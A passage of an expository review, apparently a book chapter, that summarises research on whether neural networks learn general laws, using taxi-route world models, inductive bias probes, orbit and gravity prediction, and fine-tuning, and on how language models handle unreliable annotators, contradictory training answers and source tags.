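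## Testing whether learned laws carry over to new tasks

Kepler's ellipses and Newton's laws predict nearly the same path for Mars, so correct predictions of the path don't show which of them an astronomer knows, but a new task can. One such task is to work out the strength of the Sun's pull on Mars everywhere from measurements at a few points. An astronomer who knows Newton's laws needs only one of the measurements, because the pull falls with the square of the distance, while one who knows only the ellipses has to guess at a curve through the points.

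Transfer tests apply this idea to networks. Experimenters give a trained network a little data about a new task, or disturb a task it already knows, and see how it extends what it has learned. A few examples do not determine the remaining answers, so how the network fills them in depends on its inductive bias. A transfer test might therefore distinguish a network that stores a general law from one that stores many separate results of that law.

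### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In the Manhattan taxi study mentioned earlier, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) altered a task that their networks had already learned. They trained transformers on routes between taxi pick-up and drop-off points. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E", and the network learned to predict the next turn. The training data did not include the street map, which has 4,580 intersections. On new pairs of origins and destinations, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were valid. A network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

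A program can make legal moves at a high rate without any information about the board. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect Four played with 1,000 rows until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore used two stricter measures. Compression tests whether the network accepts the same continuations after two different routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Distinction tests whether it accepts different continuations after routes to different places, where the map requires them to differ. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

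| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns forced | 10% forced | 75% forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Slightly varied shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

(Popular accounts describe the 1% condition as closing 1% of the streets.) The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes. Some streets on this map ran in impossible directions or passed over others. Routes from the true map, with random errors added at the same rate as the network's, gave a much better reconstruction, so occasional errors don't explain these flaws.

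They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map. Later work supports this for the networks trained on shortest paths, but not for the one trained on random walks. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. When they changed the encoded position to a different intersection next to the destination, the network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of test cases. When they substituted a random intersection, it did so in only 8%.

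The network sometimes lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and in unfamiliar situations the signal for the current position weakens until a wrong intersection can replace it. One such situation is being at least 60 turns into a ride with at least 20 still to go, which describes 0.1% of the states in training but 5.4% of those in the test that produced the strange map. Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network had located both routes at the correct intersection in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed. When they kept strengthening the signal for the correct position during the tests, success under adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72% and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. In the two networks trained on shortest paths, however, they could identify only 13% and 17%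 of intersections this reliably from the networks' activity.

Short training probably contributed too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) used six passes through the random-walk data instead of one. Ordinary next-token training gave a compression score of 0.65, and 85% of routes were valid when 75% of turns were forced. Also training the network to predict its own next internal state raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%.

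### The inductive bias probe

The taxi tests put a trained network in unfamiliar situations. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead tests how a trained network learns something new. Its simplest example is a walker on a line of five positions, who starts at position 1 and can step right, left or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The test is whether a network that has learned from such sequences to predict legal moves has also learned to treat these two as equivalent.

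The inductive bias probe has four steps:

1. Choose a world model to test for. It assigns a state to every input, in this case the walker's final position.
2. Invent many small tasks in which the answer depends only on the state. For each task, the researchers flipped a coin to label each position 0 or 1, and applied these labels to 100 sequences.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each task. The researchers used 100 tasks.
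4. Compare each copy's answers on sequences that it did not see during fine-tuning.

The last step doesn't measure accuracy. If no sequence in a task's data ends at position 4, either label is acceptable there, but a network that has learned the positions should give the same label to every sequence that ends at 4. The two measures are

R-IB = P( m<sub>D</sub>(x) = m<sub>D</sub>(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

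D-IB = 1 − P( m<sub>D</sub>(x) = m<sub>D</sub>(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ),

where φ(x) is the state for input x, and m<sub>D</sub>(x) is the answer from the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. R-IB is high if inputs in the same state get the same answer. D-IB is high if inputs in different states tend to get different answers. Both are necessary, since a network that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB. The researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

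When answers are continuous, requiring them to match exactly is too strict, so the probe measures how well a network's answer for one input predicts its answer for another across all the tasks. The researchers compare the result with that of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly. If the network has the right inductive bias, its answers should be closely related for the same pairs of inputs as the oracle's.

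### Good orbits, bad forces

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions either every week or every six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

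Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from the current state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The probe used 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of this state. After fine-tuning, the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. They gave it 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. An oracle given the true state predicted the forces well by copying from the two most similar examples.

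They next fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force in thousands of solar systems. To find the law behind its predictions, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The true law is F ∝ m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r². The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)). The search returned the true law every time when it was run on the oracle's predictions.

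Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had built a different law for each sample, but the formulas are weak evidence for this. Three of the five are a cosine of a sine or cosine of a mass, so they leave out distance and their values always lie between 0.54 and 1, while the true force varies over many orders of magnitude. The search probably found no simple pattern in the predictions and returned something close to a constant. The network still failed to apply Newton's law, but these formulas don't show that it learned several wrong laws instead.

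The oracle also had the advantage of receiving each planet's mass directly. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so its mass can hardly be inferred from its positions. This can't explain the whole failure, because in the test on our own solar system the researchers had rescaled the forces so that mass didn't matter. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose paths depend on both masses, and gave the network two of the answers for each pair. The probe results were still poor, and the symbolic regression returned F ∝ m<sub>1</sub>/e<sup>r</sup>.

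### The walker and Othello

The same study tested five types of network on the walker and on Othello. All of them nearly always predicted legal moves, but their probe scores were lower. On the walker task with five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. A running memory suits this task because it only has to carry forward the walker's position.

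On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. It was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. Likewise, when the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, the boards it got wrong often allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The networks apparently generalised from the part of the board that mattered for predicting the next move.

This seems to conflict with the activation edits on Othello-GPT, which showed that a similar network represents the full board and uses it. Some of Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that the probe missed this kind of knowledge. A transformer with random starting weights, fine-tuned on the same small tasks, had probe scores at least as good as those of the pre-trained one (0.71 and 0.84). The researchers also trained both transformers on a larger set of examples to predict which player had more discs.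 The pre-trained transformer was right 96% of the time, and the one with random starting weights was right 75% of the time. Pre-training had therefore given the network reusable information about the board that its probe scores didn't reflect.

The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's D-IB rose to 0.85 and its R-IB fell to 0.58. The probe still has some practical value, because the ratio of the two measures correlated with performance on new tasks about the board across networks, at between 0.46 and 0.97.

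### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of particular design choices. The first is how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. A network starts with a random code for every token, so at first bin 3,500 is no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

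Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the orbit network's token codes and recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. The force depends on distance, which is hard to compute from such a map. However, the probe examined only the codes that enter the network. Later layers may well hold a better map, since the network's predictions were very accurate.

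On a simpler task, predicting a sine wave, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the amount of training data D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D<sup>−1.15</sup> V<sup>1.33</sup>.

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes the predictions coarser.

The alternative is regression, where the network receives and predicts coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby points are similar from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Small errors build up when a network continues from its own predictions, and the predicted planet can end up in the sun or fly off to infinity. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target, so the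 network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a well-chosen amount of noise, regression beat tokens at every training set size they tried. Without noise, tokens could do better when there was a lot of data, which fits what Vafa and colleagues found.

These changes improved the predictions but did not produce Newton's law. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the parameters of the ellipse, such as its length and width, with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When the researchers cut the context to two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

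Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. Over a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² GM r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term adds the pull of gravity. A network with a long context can fit an ellipse to the past positions and follow it around. One that sees only two noisy positions has much less to fit, so computing the pull is the better method.

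### How much physics the fixes put in

Smooth coordinates and noisy training require almost no assumptions about gravity, and would suit many other continuous quantities. Limiting the context to two positions relies on a much stronger assumption, that the last two positions are enough to determine the next one. This is a substantial part of Newtonian mechanics, and the researchers chose two because they already knew it. They did not supply the inverse-square law, which the network had to learn from the data. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and co-workers that recovered the law of gravitation with a network whose design included Newton's laws of motion.

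Liu and colleagues also used simpler planetary systems. Every system had one planet, one fixed time step and a sun of the same mass, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's position. Their network never had to learn how force depends on mass, which the original test required. They used linear probes and did not run the inductive bias probe, so their results show that the network computes something very close to the force, but not that it would use the force to learn a new task from a few examples.

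The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from the reply itself, because the networks with longer contexts predicted the orbits better. A developer who chose between these networks by prediction error would have picked one that had learned ellipses rather than the more general law.

Much of this follows from the data. In both experiments each planet responded only to its sun, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Vafa and colleagues generated the positions by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Kepler's and Newton's laws make identical predictions for such orbits, so no score based on predictions alone can favour Newton's. Neither study trained a network on planets that pull noticeably on one another. Such planets would depart from their ellipses, which would give an advantage to a network that computed forces.

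The orbit experiments show that training a network to predict doesn't favor a deeper law over a shallower one that predicts the training data equally well, and that a poor encoding can make even the shallower law hard to reuse. They don't show that prediction is inherently unable to teach the deeper law. But the problem is still serious for anyone hoping to discover new physics this way, because scientists who don't yet know the law can't tell which context length or extra data would lead a network to learn it.

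### When fine-tuning bypasses what a network knows

A poor score after fine-tuning could mean the network lacks the knowledge, or that fine-tuning failed to draw on it. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, created a case where the knowledge was clearly present. Park trained a network on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The network saw only code numbers for the cities, not their coordinates, but a world map formed in its internal activity.

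Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on questions about them. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could also answer other kinds of question about the new cities, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could answer only questions about distances. Adding distance questions to another task gave worse results than using that task alone. When fine-tuning included distances, the network stored the new cities away from its map of the old ones, and a probe trained on the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as when fine-tuning left out distances. When Park included the same new cities in pre-training, the network placed them correctly.

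The network therefore had a map but failed to extend it because of the task used for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning method can matter too. In the hidden-city experiments, the model largely failed to learn the city when fine-tuning could change every layer instead of only one.

Park added new places to a known map, whereas Vafa and colleagues asked new questions about known kinds of orbit, so the two failures may have different causes. Even so, Park's result shows that failure after fine-tuning doesn't prove that knowledge is absent. The inductive bias probe tests a network together with a way of fine-tuning it. A low score is good evidence that the combination won't extrapolate from new data according to the law, which is what a scientist using the network would want to know. To find out whether the law is missing from the network itself, researchers also need probes and activation edits, as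 the taxi case showed.

Good performance also does not prove that a system has an accurate model, even if the system is built around one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested agents that learn an internal simulator and use it for simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. They ran the simulator forward on a recorded series of actions and compared its predictions with the agent's internal state after the agent had seen what really happened. Agents that learned from camera images often earned high rewards even though their simulators' predictions became inaccurate within a few steps.

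In one type of agent, the researchers removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the simulator alone. Performance on the pendulum and on a similar task dropped sharply, so the other parts had been compensating for the bad simulator. This is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which concerns only the agent's overall behaviour.

### Large language models in altered worlds

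Vafa and colleagues had no way to fine-tune commercial language models, and running the full probe on them would have been expensive, so the researchers gave a smaller test to three models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They listed 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it in the prompt, and asked for the remaining values without saying that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor.

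The masses were constant within each solar system, so a model that guessed an inverse-square law could have worked out every missing value from one of the ten. Newton's law had certainly appeared many times in the training data of all three models, so their errors more likely came from failing to identify that the law applied than from not having learned it.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, 2026) tests language models in 22 simulated worlds with altered physics, so they can't rely on textbook laws. The alterations include unusual forms of gravity, forces that change over time and hidden particles that resemble dark matter. A model proposes experiments, sees the resulting trajectories, and then submits an explanation of the world's physics and a program that implements the law. Of eleven leading models tested by May 2026, the strongest passed half of the worlds. The models consistently failed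 in worlds where they had to uncover hidden structure.

Recall of known physics can't easily explain the successes, so the best models can find at least some unfamiliar laws. But they do this by experimenting and reasoning about the results, with no further training, whereas the orbit network had to form its law during training, from data that someone else had chosen. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a test that could locate failures more precisely, because 14 of its basic scenes each change only one law and another keeps ordinary physics as a control.

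## Training on contradictory answers and unreliable sources

The orbit network's training records always gave the planets' positions correctly, but most real training data contain errors. Web pages contradict one another, and people who label the same example often disagree. Training rewards a network for predicting these errors too, so good predictions don't show whether it distinguishes them from the truth. A network that did distinguish them would have learned something about how the records are produced, as well as about the events they describe.

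### Estimating the truth and the annotators together

Statistical models can make this separation explicitly. When several people label the same examples, a model can estimate the true labels and each person's accuracy at the same time, without an answer key. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. Platanios, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Imperfect Annotations*, build on it with a neural network. Given the annotators' labels ŷ<sub>j</sub>, the probability that the true label is k is

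P(y = k | labels) = h<sub>k</sub> ∏<sub>j</sub> Q<sub>j</sub>(k, ŷ<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>l</sub> h<sub>l</sub> ∏<sub>j</sub> Q<sub>j</sub>(l, ŷ<sub>j</sub>),

where h<sub>k</sub> is the probability of k judging from the example alone, and Q<sub>j</sub>(k, ŷ) is the probability that annotator j answers ŷ when the truth is k.

Suppose three observers report whether the wind is blowing. Observer A is right 95% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. A reports wind, while B and C report calm. If wind and calm are equally likely beforehand, the joint probability of wind and these three reports is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.076, and the joint probability of calm and the same reports is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.009. The probability of wind given the reports is therefore 0.076/0.085, or about 0.89, although a majority vote would choose calm.

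The accuracies can come from the reports themselves, provided the observers err independently. Two observers with accuracies a and b agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which means that

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

A agrees with B 59% of the time and with C 59% of the time, while B and C agree 52% of the time. If a is A's accuracy, these rates give (2a − 1)² = 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.04 = 0.81, so a is either 0.95 or 0.05. In the second solution, every true label is the reverse of what it is in the first, and B and C are right 40% of the time. Platanios and colleagues note that both solutions fit the data equally well. They choose between them by assuming that most annotators are right most of the time. Their algorithm starts from a majority vote, estimates accuracies from it, re-estimates the labels, and repeats.

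Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, bring the idea into the fine-tuning of language models. Each training example is a question, an annotator's identity and that annotator's answer. With K possible answers, they model the answer as

P(answer = y | question, annotator i) = β<sub>i</sub> P<sub>θ</sub>(y | question) + (1 − β<sub>i</sub>)/K,

where P<sub>θ</sub> is the language model's own prediction and β<sub>i</sub> is the annotator's expertise. An annotator with β = 1 always answers as the model predicts, and one with β = 0 guesses. Training adjusts the model's weights and the β values together. If an annotator's labels don't fit any pattern the model can find, β falls and those labels lose their influence.

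In the hardest simulation, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. Each question had only one label, so different annotators' answers to it could not be compared. Averaged over five question-answering benchmarks, the largest model reached 64% accuracy, compared with 47% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels and 71% after training on the true labels.

On PIQA, a benchmark with two options per question, ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that was right 26% of the time, far below chance, because most of its labels were wrong. REALM reached 76%. This result is more surprising, because the reversed solution treats two of the three annotators as reliable and so would have fitted the labels better. Something besides the labels must have led training to avoid it, probably some knowledge of everyday physics that the language model already had from pre-training.

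In the simulations with three annotators, the learned β values ranked the annotators correctly on every benchmark. With five or ten annotators, the ranking was mostly correct. The values were less accurate for a mediocre annotator. Guessing among K options is right 1/K of the time, so an annotator who is right half the time on four-option questions should get a β of 0.33. REALM learned 0.33 for such an annotator on one four-option benchmark and 0.71 on another.

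The method also works on real annotators if their quality varies enough. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on labels of personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, using the 150 workers who agreed most with the dataset's reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. When they used all the labels, REALM reached 93.5% accuracy with their medium-sized model. Dawid and Skene's method followed by ordinary fine-tuning reached 91.6%, and a majority vote reached 84.9%. REALM did not help on emotion labels from trained raters whose quality varied little.

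All these methods receive the annotator's identity, and their formulas contain a quantity for reliability. A language model in pre-training gets neither of these.

### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how ordinary training handles contradictions. The training text contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the other, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all used the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on each version and measured whether they assigned higher probability to the correct or the wrong solution.

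The usual way to measure whether a network favors correct answers is to compare the correct answer with one wrong answer, which is misleading when wrong answers take several forms. Suppose a wrong answer can take four equally common forms, and a network has learned only that half of all answers are right. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.125 to each wrong one. The correct answer is then four times as probable as any single wrong answer, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable as the correct one. The more forms wrong answers take, the larger this apparent preference becomes.

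Krestnikov therefore added up every wrong solution that the error generator could produce:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ<sub>i</sub> P(false<sub>i</sub>)).

A network that only matches frequencies scores 50%, however many kinds of error there are.

| Network size (weights) | Random errors: correct answer beats one wrong answer | Random errors: share of correct answer | One false rule: share of correct answer |
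|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The network with 86 million weights preferred the correct answer to random errors, but only modestly. On a second set of problems the figure was almost the same, 59.4%, and the preference already appeared at 12 million weights. Smaller networks spread probability over solutions that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. In a related test with no errors in the training text, the smallest network gave the correct answer a share of only 64%.

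In the main experiments, Krestnikov found no preference for the truth over consistent false rules at any model size. The shares fell slightly below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. The result also held for Wikipedia paragraphs in which "Japan" always replaced "France" and "Tokyo" always replaced "Paris".

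Frequency mattered a great deal for consistent errors. The networks favoured the false rule in 72% of comparisons when it supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. When the errors were random, with four for every correct solution, the correct one still had a share of 36% at 86 million weights, well above the 20% that frequency alone would give.

### An explanation that failed its own tests

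Krestnikov originally proposed compression, the idea Freeborn used to define a compact hypothesis, as the explanation, but no longer presents it as an established mechanism after two of the experiments meant to support it failed. On this explanation, a network can store the rules of arithmetic once and use them for every correct solution, but it has to memorise random errors one at a time. A consistent false rule is about as short as the true one, so the network should learn it equally well.

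One experiment varied the number of false rules and assigned them to problems at random. Going from one rule to two left the correct answer's share of the probability almost unchanged (47.9% to 47.8%). Its success in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 79% only because the second rule split the same probability between more wrong answers.

The other experiment made a single false rule longer. The rule added a number from a fixed list to each product a·b, chosen according to the size of a. If networks disfavour rules that take more room to store, a longer list should have raised the correct answer's share. But at 86 million weights, the share was 55.6% with one number, 51.9% with four, 52.6% with 16 and 51.3% with 64.

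The first of those figures is an exception to the main result. A list with one number is a consistent false rule, yet the correct answer's share stayed above 50% at every network size and reached 63%. Unlike the rules in the main experiments, this one corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. Consistency alone therefore can't explain all the results, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

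The correct answer's share did fall when the networks could predict the error. In a further experiment with networks of 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, each wrong answer in the training text used one of ten offsets, chosen by the last digit of a number in the problem. The networks could learn this pattern. The correct answer's share, scored against the full set of about 17 possible wrong answers, fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with 54% to 57% when wrong answers were chosen at random. When the offset depended on all the numbers in the problem at once, the networks never learned the pattern, and the share stayed between 53% and 56%.

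That last condition involved no randomness, because a formula determined every wrong answer. But the formula was too hard for these networks to learn, so the errors had the same effect as noise. Whether an error counts as random or systematic therefore depends partly on the learner, and a more capable network may find a pattern in errors that a weaker one would average out.

The experiment doesn't show that the networks came to prefer the false system. At 474 million weights, the correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer that followed the pattern, with 65% of their combined probability. The drop might also reflect lower confidence in the correct answer, but Krestnikov deleted the trained networks before anyone could check.

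### Tags that mark a reliable source

Krestnikov's solutions carried no sign of their source, but real documents usually do, and a network could learn which signs accompany reliable content. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using signs that had no prior meaning.

They fine-tuned Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about famous people, whose names they replaced with made-up aliases. Some training documents were definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Here "xyz" is the alias, and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source. Other documents were questions and answers about the aliases, for example that xyz was a queen. The fine-tuning had two stages:

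1. In the first stage, definitions with one tag always matched the answers, and definitions with a second tag never did. An alias might be defined as Socrates, for instance, while the answers about it described somebody else.
2. In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases with both tags, but no questions or answers about them.

The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases to see which definitions it had internalised, meaning that it treated them as true when answering later questions. The model answered more questions correctly when the alias's definition carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but consistent across 20 repetitions with fresh tags and aliases, and it was larger when the researchers simply asked for the person's name.

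The model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, with practically the same training error. The only difference was how much it used each kind afterwards. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so it must have come from the first stage.

The model ignored the tags when each was right half the time, but relied on them too much when they were 95% reliable. It internalised false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training answers showed which definitions were false.

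Several conditions affected the result:

- **Model size.** The effect first became noticeable at one billion weights. The task relies on facts from pre-training that smaller models may lack. But a small model trained from scratch on a simpler task about numbers also showed it weakly.
- **Word order.** The effect generally appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. Language models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and the questions went from alias to person.
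- **Batch size.** The effect shrank as the model processed more examples before each adjustment of its weights.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also gave some of the new definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. Awkwardly, when they asked for the names directly, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. They don't know why. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better on the definitions with the reliable tag.

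If the model had learned that the reliable tag means "this is true", it should have favored that tag over an unknown one in both versions. The first stage may instead have made the model learn less from both familiar tags, especially the unreliable one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model learned to treat the two sources differently, but weaker evidence that it learned to trust one of them.

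### Two possible mechanisms

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest two mechanisms, which could both be at work. The first concerns gradients, the directions in which training examples push the network's weights. A small training step on a definition changes the error on a related question by about

−η ∇L<sub>definition</sub> · ∇L<sub>question</sub>,

where η is the size of the step and each ∇L is a gradient. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. The first stage may have moved the weights to a region where this is so for definitions with the reliable tag and less so for the others.

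The researchers measured the gradients for new definitions before the model had trained on them. These gradients aligned better with those of the matching questions when the definition carried the reliable tag. The effect of batch size is also consistent with an explanation based on gradient alignment, because earlier work suggests that training with small batches favours weights for which gradients agree. But large batches made the model worse at everything, so their effect is hard to interpret. Nobody has shown what causes the alignment.

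The second mechanism is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions with the two tags in slightly different places in its weights and learn to use only one of those places when answering. It would then store new definitions in the same place as old ones with the same tag. To test a simple version of this, the researchers trained linear probes on the model's activity while it processed a question about an alias. The probes couldn't identify which tag the alias's definition had carried, except when the definitions put the alias before the tag.

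A failed linear probe doesn't prove that information is absent, as the first Othello probes showed, but the failure here makes it unlikely that the model checks a fact's source each time it uses the fact. The tag seems to have affected how much the model learned from a definition and then left little trace. If a trusted source later turned out to be unreliable, a model like this would have no easy way to find what it had learned from that source.

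*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which the sources contradict each other. A reliable source states that a chatbot does one task, and an unreliable source states that it does another. For some chatbots, the training data also include examples of the chatbot's behaviour, which match the reliable source. The experiment tests which source the model follows for chatbots without such examples. *Out-of-Context Abduction* counts both experiments as abduction, in which the model infers the source's reliability as the explanation. The behaviour fits this description, but a shift in gradients could also produce it without the model representing any hypothesis about the source.

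### Source labels in pre-training

In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, reliable definitions were those that helped to predict other documents. A document can do this without being truer than the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a network stores when most of its training text is useless. They trained networks on made-up biographies that gave details such as each person's birthday, university and employer. One-eighth of the text was about people whose details appeared 100 times each. The other seven-eighths was junk, drawn from biographies of 100 million people, most of whom appeared at most once.

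Networks trained with the junk stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge per weight as networks trained without it, even though both saw the useful biographies equally often. When every useful biography started with a special token, the reduction was only to one-half. The networks were not told what the token meant, so they must have learned during training that the text after it was worth storing.

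The junk biographies were useless only because they rarely recurred. They weren't false, and nothing contradicted them. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced them with biographies of just 1,000 people, repeated many times, the junk did no harm. The token therefore marked facts that would recur, and popular falsehoods also recur. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own result, that a model could treat conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings as reliable because so many documents support them.

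Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested source labels on real web text. For the first 90% of training, they put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of it. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way did as well on average across ten benchmarks as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

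The domains still affected the model's answers. On a common-sense test without worked examples, it scored 54.7% with no domain in the prompt. Adding a trivia site's domain raised the score to 60.9%, and adding the domain of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. The model had therefore learned to associate different sources with different kinds of answer.

This doesn't mean that the model learned more from the better sources. Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random code and got the same average score, 56.7%. They conclude that the labels help by grouping documents. But a model can still learn which codes are dependable, just as Pythia learned about random tags. Topic labels are better evidence, because they worked almost as well, at 56.6%, and a topic such as "technology leader biography" reveals little about whether the writer is careful. Gao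 and colleagues leave open whether the model learns to favour useful groups or just better organises what it learns. The topic labels make the second explanation at least as plausible.

### Inferring what kind of writer produced a text

Most pre-training text has no label, but its style and content give clues about the writer. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that language models use these clues to infer a "persona", a type of writer. Truthful writers tend to share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that groups these writers together could then predict that a writer who is right about vaccines will also be right about the climate.

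Their evidence comes partly from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, which they gave to Alpaca, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. A linear probe on the model's activity before it began its answer predicted whether the answer would be truthful. The probe scored about 65% on a measure that combines precision and recall, which is better than chance but far from perfect. The question alone must therefore contain some clue about which kind of answer the model will give.

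They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions didn't raise it. Since facts about blood types don't help with questions about the weather, the training must have changed something more general than the model's knowledge.

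The fine-tuning could have changed something shallower than a persona, though. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of questions about misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%, so on these questions the evidence that the effect carries over is much clearer for untruthful fine-tuning.

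For more control, the researchers built a small artificial world in which made-up writers produced equations with invented operators. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. Each training example named its writer. The researchers trained a small transformer on these equations but left out some writers' use of the fourth operator, to see how the network would interpret it for those writers.

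In one version, two of the three writers with complete data almost always used the true meanings of the operators, and the third almost always used the false ones. The network then predicted that a writer who was truthful on three operators would be truthful on the fourth, and that an untruthful writer would be untruthful on it. In the other version, each of the three writers with complete data was truthful about a different pair of operators. The network then predicted that the most truthful writer with incomplete data would use the false meaning of the fourth operator, because the most similar writer with complete data did so.

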